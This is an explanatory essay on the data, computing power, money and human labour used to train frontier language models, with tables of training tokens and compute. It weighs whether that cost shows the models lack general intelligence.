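# The data, compute and human labour behind frontier language models, and what they imply about machine intelligence

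## How language models are built, and the argument from their cost

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models, and the most capable models at any given time are known as frontier models. Companies build them using enormous amounts of text, computing power and paid human work. Critics argue that a system cannot be intelligent in the way that people are if it needs far more than a person does to learn the same things.

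### Predicting the next token

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. The model consists of a fixed procedure for calculation and a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Everything the model learns in training is stored in these numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token.

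Given the words "She filled the kettle and made a pot of", a new model, whose parameters are still random, spreads its probability thinly over the whole vocabulary. A partly trained model might give "tea" a probability of 60 per cent. The training program then calculates an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the original text. If that token was "tea", the error is −ln 0.6, or about 0.5. If the model had given "tea" only 2 per cent, the error would be about 3.9. The program then calculates whether a tiny increase or decrease in each parameter would have lowered the error, and adjusts the parameter slightly in that direction.

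Pretraining consists of repeating this step over a huge body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations, such as additions or multiplications, on decimal numbers. (The AI Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers any mathematical operation or assignment on such numbers.) A FLOP figure for training is the total number of operations, not the number per second.

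The error measure doesn't capture how a model gets its predictions right. A model can do well on "The square root of 144 is" because its parameters store that sentence or because they encode a way of finding square roots. So the description "it only predicts the next token" is accurate for pretraining but doesn't establish much about how a model works. A commenter summing up a post at Astral Codex Ten made a similar point, that the phrase doesn't help in deciding whether a system is intelligent.

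Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet trained to answer questions. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, Verma (2026) gives the example of a user who types in a question about the capital of France. The base model may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, since quiz questions tend to come in lists.

### From predictor to assistant

Post-training is everything that developers do to the base model after pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining uses large amounts of data and computing power, while post-training uses a moderate amount of computing power and a lot of human labour, although artificially generated data is reducing the labour needed.

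It usually begins with demonstrations, which are good answers to sample requests written by people or stronger models. The training program runs the same next-token step on these answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers this under instruction fine-tuning.

In many training recipes, the next step is to collect human preference ratings. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, an annotator looks at two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). That probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 88 per cent when A's score is two points higher. Developers then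 adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

When a program can check the answers to a task, a checking function can replace the reward model, which estimates human preferences, while the rest of preference training stays the same. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose a coat costs 60 euros after a 25 per cent discount, and the model must find the original price. It writes eight attempts without being shown how to solve the problem. Three end with the correct answer, 80, and the checker gives each of them 1. The other five end with wrong answers, such as 75, and get 0. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the training program compares each attempt's score with the group's average, here 0.375. It then makes the steps in the three correct attempts more probable and the steps in the other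 five less probable.

If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average, and the program has no basis for preferring one over another. Verma ran into this with a small model he was training to use a search engine. Its early queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the format check, and the reward stayed flat until he trained the model on a few hundred well-formed examples. This affects cost because trial and error works only if the model can already succeed on some attempts, and human demonstrations are one way to get it to that point.

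Many tasks, such as advising a patient or drafting a contract, have no single checkable answer. For these, developers grade answers with a rubric, which is a list of criteria. The template in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfalls, each with a weight. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) write that a common way to calculate the reward is to add up the points for the criteria an answer meets. They propose a statistical model instead.

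Company documents show the same ingredients. OpenAI lists the sources for GPT-5.5 as public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. It trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists code, prose in several languages, synthetic text, and prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning.

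### Learning inside the prompt

Once training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that a deployed model therefore does not learn in the usual engineering sense, and that most designs have no long-term memory the model can edit. The model can still pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. For example, a user can type a few English sentences with their French translations, add one more English sentence, and get its translation.

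OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), made in-context learning famous. The researchers tested the model with no examples in the prompt, with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the model scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 respectively, so the examples added at most 3.5 points. It is therefore hard to say how much of in-context learning is learning and how much is the model identifying, from a few hints, something it had already learned in training. The same uncertainty applies when people cite in-context learning as proof that models learn quickly.

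### The argument in steps

Noam Chomsky gave an early popular version of the argument. In an essay quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that the human mind is an efficient system "that operates with small amounts of information". In the same essay, which Futurism also quoted, he called ChatGPT a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel has since made a more detailed case in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which also counts the human help that models receive. He argues that, for each skill, developers pay specialists to write worked examples and rubrics, then have the model practise far more than any student would.

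Put in order, the argument runs:

1. The models needed far more data, computing power and human help than a person needs for comparable skill.
2. A learner that needs so much more acquires its skill by accumulating patterns.
3. General intelligence is something other than accumulated patterns.

So the models are capable tools without general intelligence.

Premise 1 is a comparison, and its result depends on what is counted on each side. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) compares the words a child hears with the text the largest models train on, and the energy a brain uses with the energy a training run uses. These are natural choices, but others are possible.

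Premise 2 draws a conclusion about how language models work from how much they cost to build, and it seems the most open to doubt of the three. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) reports one view that could connect the two, which is that brains are better at forming compact abstractions, whereas language models mainly encode a vast collection of "special cases" and reuse them. A learner of that kind would need a great many examples. But a learner may also need many examples because it starts with no useful assumptions about the world, or because its training method extracts little from each one, and it may still end up with a general procedure. High cost is therefore some evidence for premise 2, but how much depends on what researchers find when they test the finished models and look inside them.

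Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) give the fullest defence of premise 3 in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They separate capability from intelligence. A pocket calculator has many efficient routines for arithmetic, but it cannot draw analogies between them or modify one to make another. A gifted mathematician does "more with less", explaining more and more phenomena with a few basic ideas, and they see little reason to expect that of a system whose developers have trained it to do well on endless benchmarks. Their objection is mostly to how the finished model works, so someone could accept all of it and still think the resources used in training are irrelevant.

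The steps also leave a gap, because the conclusion follows only if "acquires its skill by accumulating patterns" means that the learner ends up with patterns and nothing more. Some writers who start from the resources the models need draw much weaker conclusions. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* grants that the models combine pieces of knowledge and generalise from known examples, and concludes only that they are, for now, a poor model of human language. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a Wellesley College page, makes a claim that is much easier to defend: the models do not develop their abilities in anything like the human way, even if one believes the abilities themselves are similar.

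Critics of the argument have four main replies:

- Efficiency is not part of intelligence: a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year, in the example of Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, whose 2026 commentary in *Nature* is the subject of Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.
- Premise 1 miscounts the human baseline, because it leaves out what evolution and the senses contributed.
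- Trained models now learn new things cheaply, whatever it cost to build them.
- The intelligence is real but belongs to the people behind the data, much as the philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, credits the programmers of an imagined giant look-up table and not the table.

As paraphrased by Johnson, a writer at their university, Chen's group regard speed and efficiency as possible products of general intelligence rather than part of it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) traces the opposite view, that intelligence is efficient learning, to François Chollet. Crediting the people behind the data is also complicated. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) observes that people, too, know far more than they have experienced, largely because of language.

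### Total cost and marginal cost

"What it cost to learn" can mean the total cost or the marginal cost. If F is everything it takes to get from random parameters to a broadly competent model, and m is what it takes to add one more skill, then the total cost with n added skills of equal difficulty is F + nm, and the marginal cost is m. People also have an F, which consists of childhood, schooling and, on some accounts, the evolutionary history before them.

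The distinction matters because the reply from evolution, if it works, justifies only a large F. Patel responds on the Dwarkesh Podcast that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while a pretrained model still needs many experts for each new skill. In-context learning seems to show the opposite. The two claims conflict partly because they concern different kinds of skill. A developer pays for a skill that lasts and works reliably for millions of users, while someone who puts three examples in a prompt gets a skill that lasts only for the session.

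A low m can mislead because the "new" skill may have been close to something in the training data, so a fair test needs tasks that are far from it. A high m can also mislead, since the company may have been paying for the last few points of reliability when the model could already do the job most of the time.

It is also not obvious whose costs belong in F. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a cheap route to powerful capabilities. It is cheap because somebody has already paid for the teacher. We can choose whether to add the teacher's cost to the student's, just as we can choose whether to count the centuries of other people's work condensed in a schoolchild's textbook.

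Patel notes that a company can spread its outlay over billions of sessions, so even wildly inefficient training may be profitable. The cost per use therefore matters to the business, but it is not evidence about the model's intelligence.

### Patterns, tools and intelligence

The claims "it uses patterns", "it is a tool" and "it is not intelligent" each need separate evidence, though people tend to treat them as one claim in everyday versions of the argument.

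Few dispute that language models use patterns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI systems as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data. But it uses the word "patterns" for everything from simple word associations to the abstract features that a network builds up layer by layer. The inverse-square law is also a pattern, and Krakauer and colleagues offer it as a model of intelligent compression because it carries over from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics. The important questions are which patterns a system has and how widely they apply.

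"Tool" has several senses, most of which concern who sets the goals and who bears responsibility. Chen's group argue that something can wait for questions and still be intelligent, and they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, thinks this conclusion is too hasty, since general intelligence may plausibly require forming new goals in new situations. If he is right, the models fall short for a reason unrelated to cost, since his objection would apply equally to a model that had learned everything from one book.

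The disagreement about intelligence itself is partly over what counts as evidence. Chen and his colleagues infer intelligence in machines as people infer it in each other, from conversation and problem-solving. They hold that a model that performs well enough across enough domains has already met the standard people apply to one another. Maudlin answers that the inference works between people because each already knows that an ordinary human brain produced the other's behaviour, whereas an observer of a language model knows that a large team of engineers built it. He considers a system's history, including the scale of its training, legitimate evidence about what its performance means.

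## How much data the models are trained on

Developers measure training data in tokens, and the largest training sets they have disclosed contain tens of trillions. Nearly all the public figures are for open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The companies behind the leading closed models describe the kinds of data they use but not the amount.

### Disclosed training sets

Newer models have replaced those in the 2024 and 2025 rows of the table below. All the counts are the developers' own except the one for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which is second-hand, from *Xiaomi at the Trillion-Parameter Table* by the newsletter writer akmaier. The count for Kimi K2 comes from the report *Kimi K2* (2025). The other 2026 counts come from the technical reports *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), *GLM-5* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026), and from Xiaomi's model card for *MiMo-V2.5*.

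| Model | Developer | Date | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 2024 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 14.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 40 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 15.5 |
| Solar Open | Upstage | January 2026 | 19.7 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University | February 2026 | 28.5 |
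| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 2026 | 48 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | 2026 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | June 2026 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | June 2026 | 33 |
| Motif 3 | Motif | August 2026 | 12.5 |

Even open developers do not always put the number of training tokens where readers would look for it. The model card summary for *Kimi K3*, one of the strongest open models of 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and the number of layers, but no token count.

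Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 131 million words a year and need about 205,000 years to finish. The token-to-word conversion is rough because three quarters is an average for English prose, and training sets also contain code, mathematics and many other languages.

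The counts have grown more slowly than people expected. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research organisation Epoch AI, said in Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast* that training sets were growing by 200 per cent a year, which means tripling. At that rate, they would have grown from Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens to 135 trillion by the middle of 2026. The largest count in the table is about a third of that. Closed models may have kept to the trend, but nobody outside the companies can check.

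A token count records how much data the developers used, which can be much more than the model needed. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from Epoch AI, cites a rule of thumb that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best result for a fixed amount of computing. By that rule, a model with 70 billion parameters should get 1.4 trillion tokens, but Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about ten times as many. Developers do this on purpose, because a small model trained on a lot of data is cheaper to run than a large model of the same ability trained on less.

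So the first premise of the argument from cost, which is about how much data the models needed, can't use the table's number as it stands. But the models would still compare poorly with people after the correction, since even a tenth of Qwen 3's training set would take a person over 20,000 years to read.

Two models can also learn very different amounts from nearly the same quantity of data. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, the base version of Flash scored 30.1 and the base version of Pro scored 55.2. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash has 284 billion, so the most likely explanation is that Pro has more room to store facts. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam-style test that also requires reasoning, the gap was only about five points.

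### Estimating the closed models

Outsiders can try to estimate the amount of training data from the amount of computation used in training. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. If C is the total number of operations, N the number of parameters used for each token and D the number of tokens, then C ≈ 6ND, so D ≈ C/(6N).

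If a company uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a run and the model uses 500 billion parameters per token, the formula gives 100 trillion tokens. With 250 billion parameters it gives 200 trillion tokens, and with a trillion it gives 50 trillion. Outsiders have to guess N from things like a model's price and speed, and any error in N makes D wrong by the same factor. They usually have to guess C as well. To estimate it from a chip count, they also need the length of the run and the share of the chips' capacity that the developer used. Mistral AI reports in *Mistral 3*, for instance, that it trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips.

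The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives poor estimates of training data for models whose token counts are public. Most large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion. The rule predicts 0.26 trillion tokens from the smaller number and 5.7 trillion from the larger, but the model was trained on 32 trillion. For V4-Pro, the total parameter count gives 32 trillion, which is almost exactly right, but this looks like luck given the result for Flash.

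On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, but he doesn't show a calculation. He also guesses that they have roughly 5 trillion parameters, which at 20 tokens per parameter would be 100 trillion tokens, in the middle of his range. The bottom of the range is plausible because several open models have already reached it, but there is no comparable public evidence for the top. Only the developer of a closed model knows whether it was trained on 30 trillion tokens or 300 trillion, so outsiders can't verify claims that depend on the difference.

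### What a token count hides

Different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The tokenizer for Motif 3 has "superword" tokens that span several words, so it splits a given document into fewer tokens. If one tokenizer averages four bytes of text per token and another five, a corpus that counts as 12.5 trillion tokens under the first counts as 10 trillion under the second. Small differences between rows of the table are therefore weak evidence that one model was trained on more text than another.

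The developers also count tokens after filtering. The GLM-5 team used classifiers, small programs that sort documents, to pick out good web pages. They trained one classifier using Wikipedia entries to find useful knowledge in pages of middling quality. For mathematics and science, language models graded the documents and the team kept only the most educational ones. A trillion tokens chosen this way probably teach a model much more than a trillion tokens of raw web text, even though the token count is the same.

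Repetition also affects the count, because a text normally adds to the total each time the model goes through it. DeepSeek describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens and training runs of 32 and 33 trillion, or about one pass overall. But developers often show the model some of the material more than once. Towards the end of the run, the GLM-5 team increased the share of long documents and of agent trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a model carrying out a task with tools. *GLM-5* gives the number of unique tokens for one part of its data, about 160 billion for some 10 million pairs of software problems and proposed fixes, but readers can't tell from a single total how much of a whole corpus was distinct.

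Adding up the rows also wouldn't show how much text the industry as a whole has used, because developers' datasets overlap. About 70 per cent of Motif 3's data comes from collections that Nvidia has published for anyone to use, and every developer crawls the same web.

### Text written by models

A growing part of the data is synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote it. Upstage, the Korean company behind Solar Open, had too little good Korean text, so it generated 4.5 trillion tokens with its own earlier model and other open models. This was equal to about 23 per cent of the full training set. The synthetic share reached 64 per cent in the later phases of training, when developers usually use their best data.

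Other developers are more selective about synthetic data. The GLM-5 team excluded synthetic documents from the mathematics and science data but used synthetic agent trajectories, presumably because people rarely write down every step of a task on a computer. DeepSeek removes batches of auto-generated and templated web pages to lower the risk of model collapse, a loss of quality and variety that can occur when models learn from the output of other models. Removing such pages is compatible with training on synthetic data, because developers who generate text for a purpose can choose the source material and check the results, but they have no such control over machine-written pages from the web.

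It is unclear how to count synthetic text when comparing models with people. If a model paraphrases an encyclopaedia article ten times, the paraphrases contain about ten times as many tokens as the article but almost no new facts. Still, a model trained on them may need all ten versions to learn the facts reliably, in which case they are part of the data it needed.

A model can learn from another model without training on any text it generated. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes how Meta used a form of distillation to train its small model Muse Glimmer this way. Meta recorded the 256 highest-scoring candidates for the next token from a teacher model, Muse Spark, and for the first 95 per cent of pretraining it trained the small model only to match the teacher's probabilities. After "made a pot of", for example, the small model would learn that "tea" was the most likely next word, "coffee"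 was also likely and "soup" was less so. Each token therefore provides more information than usual. The small model's token count excludes the data that trained the teacher to make these predictions.

### Images, video and practice attempts

The token counts for MiMo-V2.5 and Llama 4 Scout include more than text. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and his colleagues count an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens. An hour of video is then about 108,000 tokens, while an hour of reading at 250 words a minute is about 20,000. Many of the video frames would be nearly identical, so a mixed total can't be meaningfully converted into years of reading.

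Post-training adds very little to these totals. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a breakdown for SmolLM3, a small open model. Its developers used 8 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining and another 3.2 trillion in later refining stages, but only 37.5 billion unique tokens in post-training, about 0.3 per cent of the earlier total.

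In reinforcement learning, the model also trains on practice attempts it writes itself, which pretraining token counts don't include. The GLM-5 team sampled 32 attempts per problem when training on reasoning problems, while Patel gives a figure of hundreds to thousands per task. With 100,000 problems and an average of 10,000 tokens per attempt, 32 attempts per problem would produce 32 billion tokens, and 1,000 attempts per problem would produce a trillion.

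Patel calls the process a kind of synthetic data generation, in which computing power goes into finding the good answers. That seems right, but the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much information the model receives from outside. When the checker only marks an answer right or wrong, as in GLM-5's reasoning stage, each verdict carries at most one bit of information. The 3.2 million attempts in the example would therefore bring in at most 400 kilobytes of verdicts, on top of the problems themselves. Conclusions about how efficiently the model learned from its practice will differ greatly depending on whether the data is taken to be the 32 billion tokens in those attempts or the 400 kilobytes of verdicts.

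### How much human text there is

Villalobos and his colleagues estimate the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This "effective" stock excludes text too poor to train on and allows for developers using the same text several times. They say that repetition raised their estimate by a factor of two to five, which suggests that the central figure corresponds to between 60 and 150 trillion tokens of distinct text.

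Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) reached a similar order of magnitude. It estimated that developers might gather 40 to 90 trillion tokens of English text by crawling more of the web and using harder-to-reach sources. It also estimated that people exchange about 150 trillion tokens with each other every day, so the shortage is of recorded, public language.

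Epoch's June 2024 figure was a large revision. In 2022 its researchers had expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They changed their minds partly because later work showed that carefully filtered web pages, which are much more plentiful than books and papers, can also be better training material. They now forecast an 80 per cent chance that models would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

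Open models have not used up the stock of public human text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are 11 per cent of the central estimate, and the 48 trillion of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which are not all text, are 16 per cent. At the low end of the interval, MiMo-V2.5's total would be almost half the stock. A closed model in Patel's range, with several hundred trillion tokens, would have needed about as much public human text as exists in usable form, repeats included. If such a model exists, a large part of its data is probably synthetic, private or not text.

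### What developers do as it runs short

Private messages are a large potential source of training data. Educating Silicon estimates that stored instant messages contain 650 trillion tokens and stored email 1,200 trillion, together about six times Epoch's stock. Villalobos and his colleagues doubted that developers would use them at scale, because doing so raises legal problems and the messages are split among competing companies. Buying data has been more practical. According to Cheddar's *AI gold rush for chatbot data could run out of human written text*, by June 2024 OpenAI and Google were racing to secure high-quality data and sometimes paying for it.

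In 2024, the Epoch researchers wrote that synthetic text had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. Solar Open's developers have since used it throughout a general training set. Their work is evidence that the method is practical, but it does not show how heavily a developer can rely on synthetic text before quality suffers.

A developer can also keep the data fixed and build a larger model, which learns more from each token. In Epoch's simple model, with the data held at 300 trillion tokens, the gains equal those from up to a hundredfold increase in computing power, then level off. After that, progress depends on new kinds of data or on methods that let models learn more from the same amount. The researchers expected such methods to succeed because companies would spend much more on them once data became scarcer than chips.

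That expectation bears on the argument from cost. While public text was nearly free and chips were scarce, developers had little reason to economise on data, so the size of today's training sets partly reflects prices. But prices don't explain all of it. Patel doubts that developers have made much progress on sample efficiency in recent years, even though the reward would be enormous, and he thinks most of the improvement in models has come from wider and better data.

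## How much computing power and money training takes

When a developer publishes a model's size and the number of tokens in its training run, anyone can work out how much computing the run took. The formula is again C ≈ 6ND, where N counts only the active parameters, the ones the model uses on any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

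or 3.3 million billion billion operations. Epoch AI lists the same figure in its database. The rule also reproduces Epoch's figure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V4-Flash trained on more than twice as many tokens as V3, but it has only about a third as many active parameters, so its run took less computing.

### From operations to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch analysis, turn operations into money with this formula:

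cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip per hour

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed used for the model's own arithmetic, and it is always well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation, and then by the 3,600 seconds in an hour, gives the useful work one chip does in an hour.

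Denain and Wu assume that Nvidia's H800, the chip DeepSeek used, runs at 15 to 35 per cent utilisation in pretraining and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Its peak speed is 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in FP8, a number format that gives up some precision for speed and that DeepSeek used for most of V3's arithmetic. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, the run takes about 2.4 million chip-hours and costs about $4.8 million. Across the two ranges, the cost varies from $2.6 million to $12 million.

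DeepSeek estimated the cost at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each. This excluded earlier research and experiments. The chip-hours imply a utilisation of about 22 per cent, so the formula agrees well with the developer's figures.

The conversion is less reliable for reinforcement learning. The model has to write out its practice attempts token by token, which leaves much of each chip's capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for this stage in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. At 5 per cent, an operation costs five times as much as it does at 25 per cent, so two models trained with the same number of FLOP can cost very different amounts.

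### The largest runs

Epoch also estimates training compute for closed models, and gives each estimate a confidence level. The last column of the table shows each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | confident | none |
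| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | confident | 133.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | likely | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 148.2 |

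Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. It lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. If the trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run by September 2026 would have been about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Growth may have slowed, or a company may have done a run that large whose compute outsiders cannot estimate. Epoch's database has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all closed models from the first half of 2026.

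Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. Using Epoch's data, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. The computing used in the largest known run grew about 24-fold over the same period, so the cost per operation must have fallen considerably.

These dollar figures are rough. Denain and Wu's formula, with the standard H800 speed and the same middle values as before, gives $1.1 billion for Grok 4, about twice Epoch's estimate. Part of the gap is probably due to method, since the formula is based on rental prices, while Epoch usually adds up the cost of energy and wear on hardware. Denain and Wu also chose low utilisation figures because the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections.

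Better models don't always take more computing power to train. OpenAI very likely used less to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. New post-training methods for reasoning models then made extra post-training far more useful. In Epoch's illustration, a developer could match a model that had $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new methods. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and the size of the effect depends on the benchmark.

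OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch, it didn't because this needed more experiments and post-training data than the company had time to gather under pressure from rivals, especially in coding. The saving was also hard to repeat. By one estimate that Epoch cites, developers can scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at a hundredth of the pretraining budget would match it in eight months, and further scaling would then need a much larger total budget.

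In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its computing power, so the fivefold yearly growth applies to the largest training runs and not to the best models.

### The final run and the research behind it

All the figures so far are for the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Before that run, developers run experiments at smaller scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu compared final runs with total spending on research computing at three companies. For the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI, maker of the GLM models), they took the spending from documents published for their listings on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

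| Company | Period | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are estimates because none of the companies reports what its final runs cost. Denain and Wu applied their formula to the models each Chinese company released. They started one quarter after the spending period began, because companies spend the money months before a release. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share is 12.2 per cent, but this is too low because the total still includes any research that went into them.

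The $5 billion figure for OpenAI also rests on an assumption. Press reports put training at $3 billion and amortisation of research computing, the share of an earlier outlay booked in a given year, at $1 billion. Epoch assumed that OpenAI spreads research computing costs over two years, so it counted the $1 billion as $2 billion. The total fits the company's accounts, which came out later. According to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, based on audited documents, OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on all research and development in 2024, including salaries. TechSpot gives $19.18 billion for 2025.

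The newest figures are for Anthropic, which reported in its stock-market listing filing that it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracts $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free users, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's total computing bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

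Anthropic doesn't report the cost of its final training runs separately. If they took the same share of spending as at the other three companies, they would have cost between about $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026 for all the models it trained. This extrapolation is probably too high, because the $5.93 billion includes everyday use of Claude by Anthropic's staff. It excludes payments to the people who write and grade training data.

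### Which sum is the cost

The figure of under $6 million for DeepSeek-V3 covers one training run using a method that was already known. Estimates that a frontier model cost billions usually include the search for a method, so both figures can be right.

The first premise of the argument from cost is about how much the learner needed. The final training run is the closest match, because it sets the released model's parameters. Most failed experiments taught the engineers something but left no trace in the model. Counting them as part of the model's learning would be like counting the history of failed teaching methods as part of one child's schooling.

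Part of the research budget, though, pays for synthetic data, which the model does learn from. Epoch asks whether a small model's training compute should include the computing that went into a larger model that wrote its data, but leaves the question open. A fair count of the computing a model needed is probably somewhat more than the final run used and well below what the whole research budget paid for.

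If most of the money goes into discovery, a competitor who already knows what works should be able to repeat the result for much less, and should use a larger share of its research computing for final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally. Even MiniMax used more than three quarters of its research computing for other work, so companies evidently still need to experiment when they know a method has worked elsewhere.

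### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The computing needed to reach a given level of performance has dropped quickly. DeepSeek-V3 came 21 months after GPT-4 and scored higher on Epoch's index with less than a sixth of the computing. Kimi K2.5 came five months after GPT-5 and got within two points of its score with about an eleventh of the computing, if the speculative figure for GPT-5 is right. Kimi K2.5 also slightly outscored Grok 4 with about a ninetieth of the computing, but that comparison is less informative because Epoch thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. In all three pairs, the scores' uncertainty ranges overlap.

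Running a model has also become cheaper. Epoch finds that the price of using a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. These figures don't directly measure the cost of training.

The cost of training a model therefore depends partly on when it was trained. Kimi K2.5 reached nearly the same score as GPT-5 with less computing, but nobody would conclude from this that it is more intelligent. Anyone who argues from cost has to explain why the same inference would work between a model and a person.

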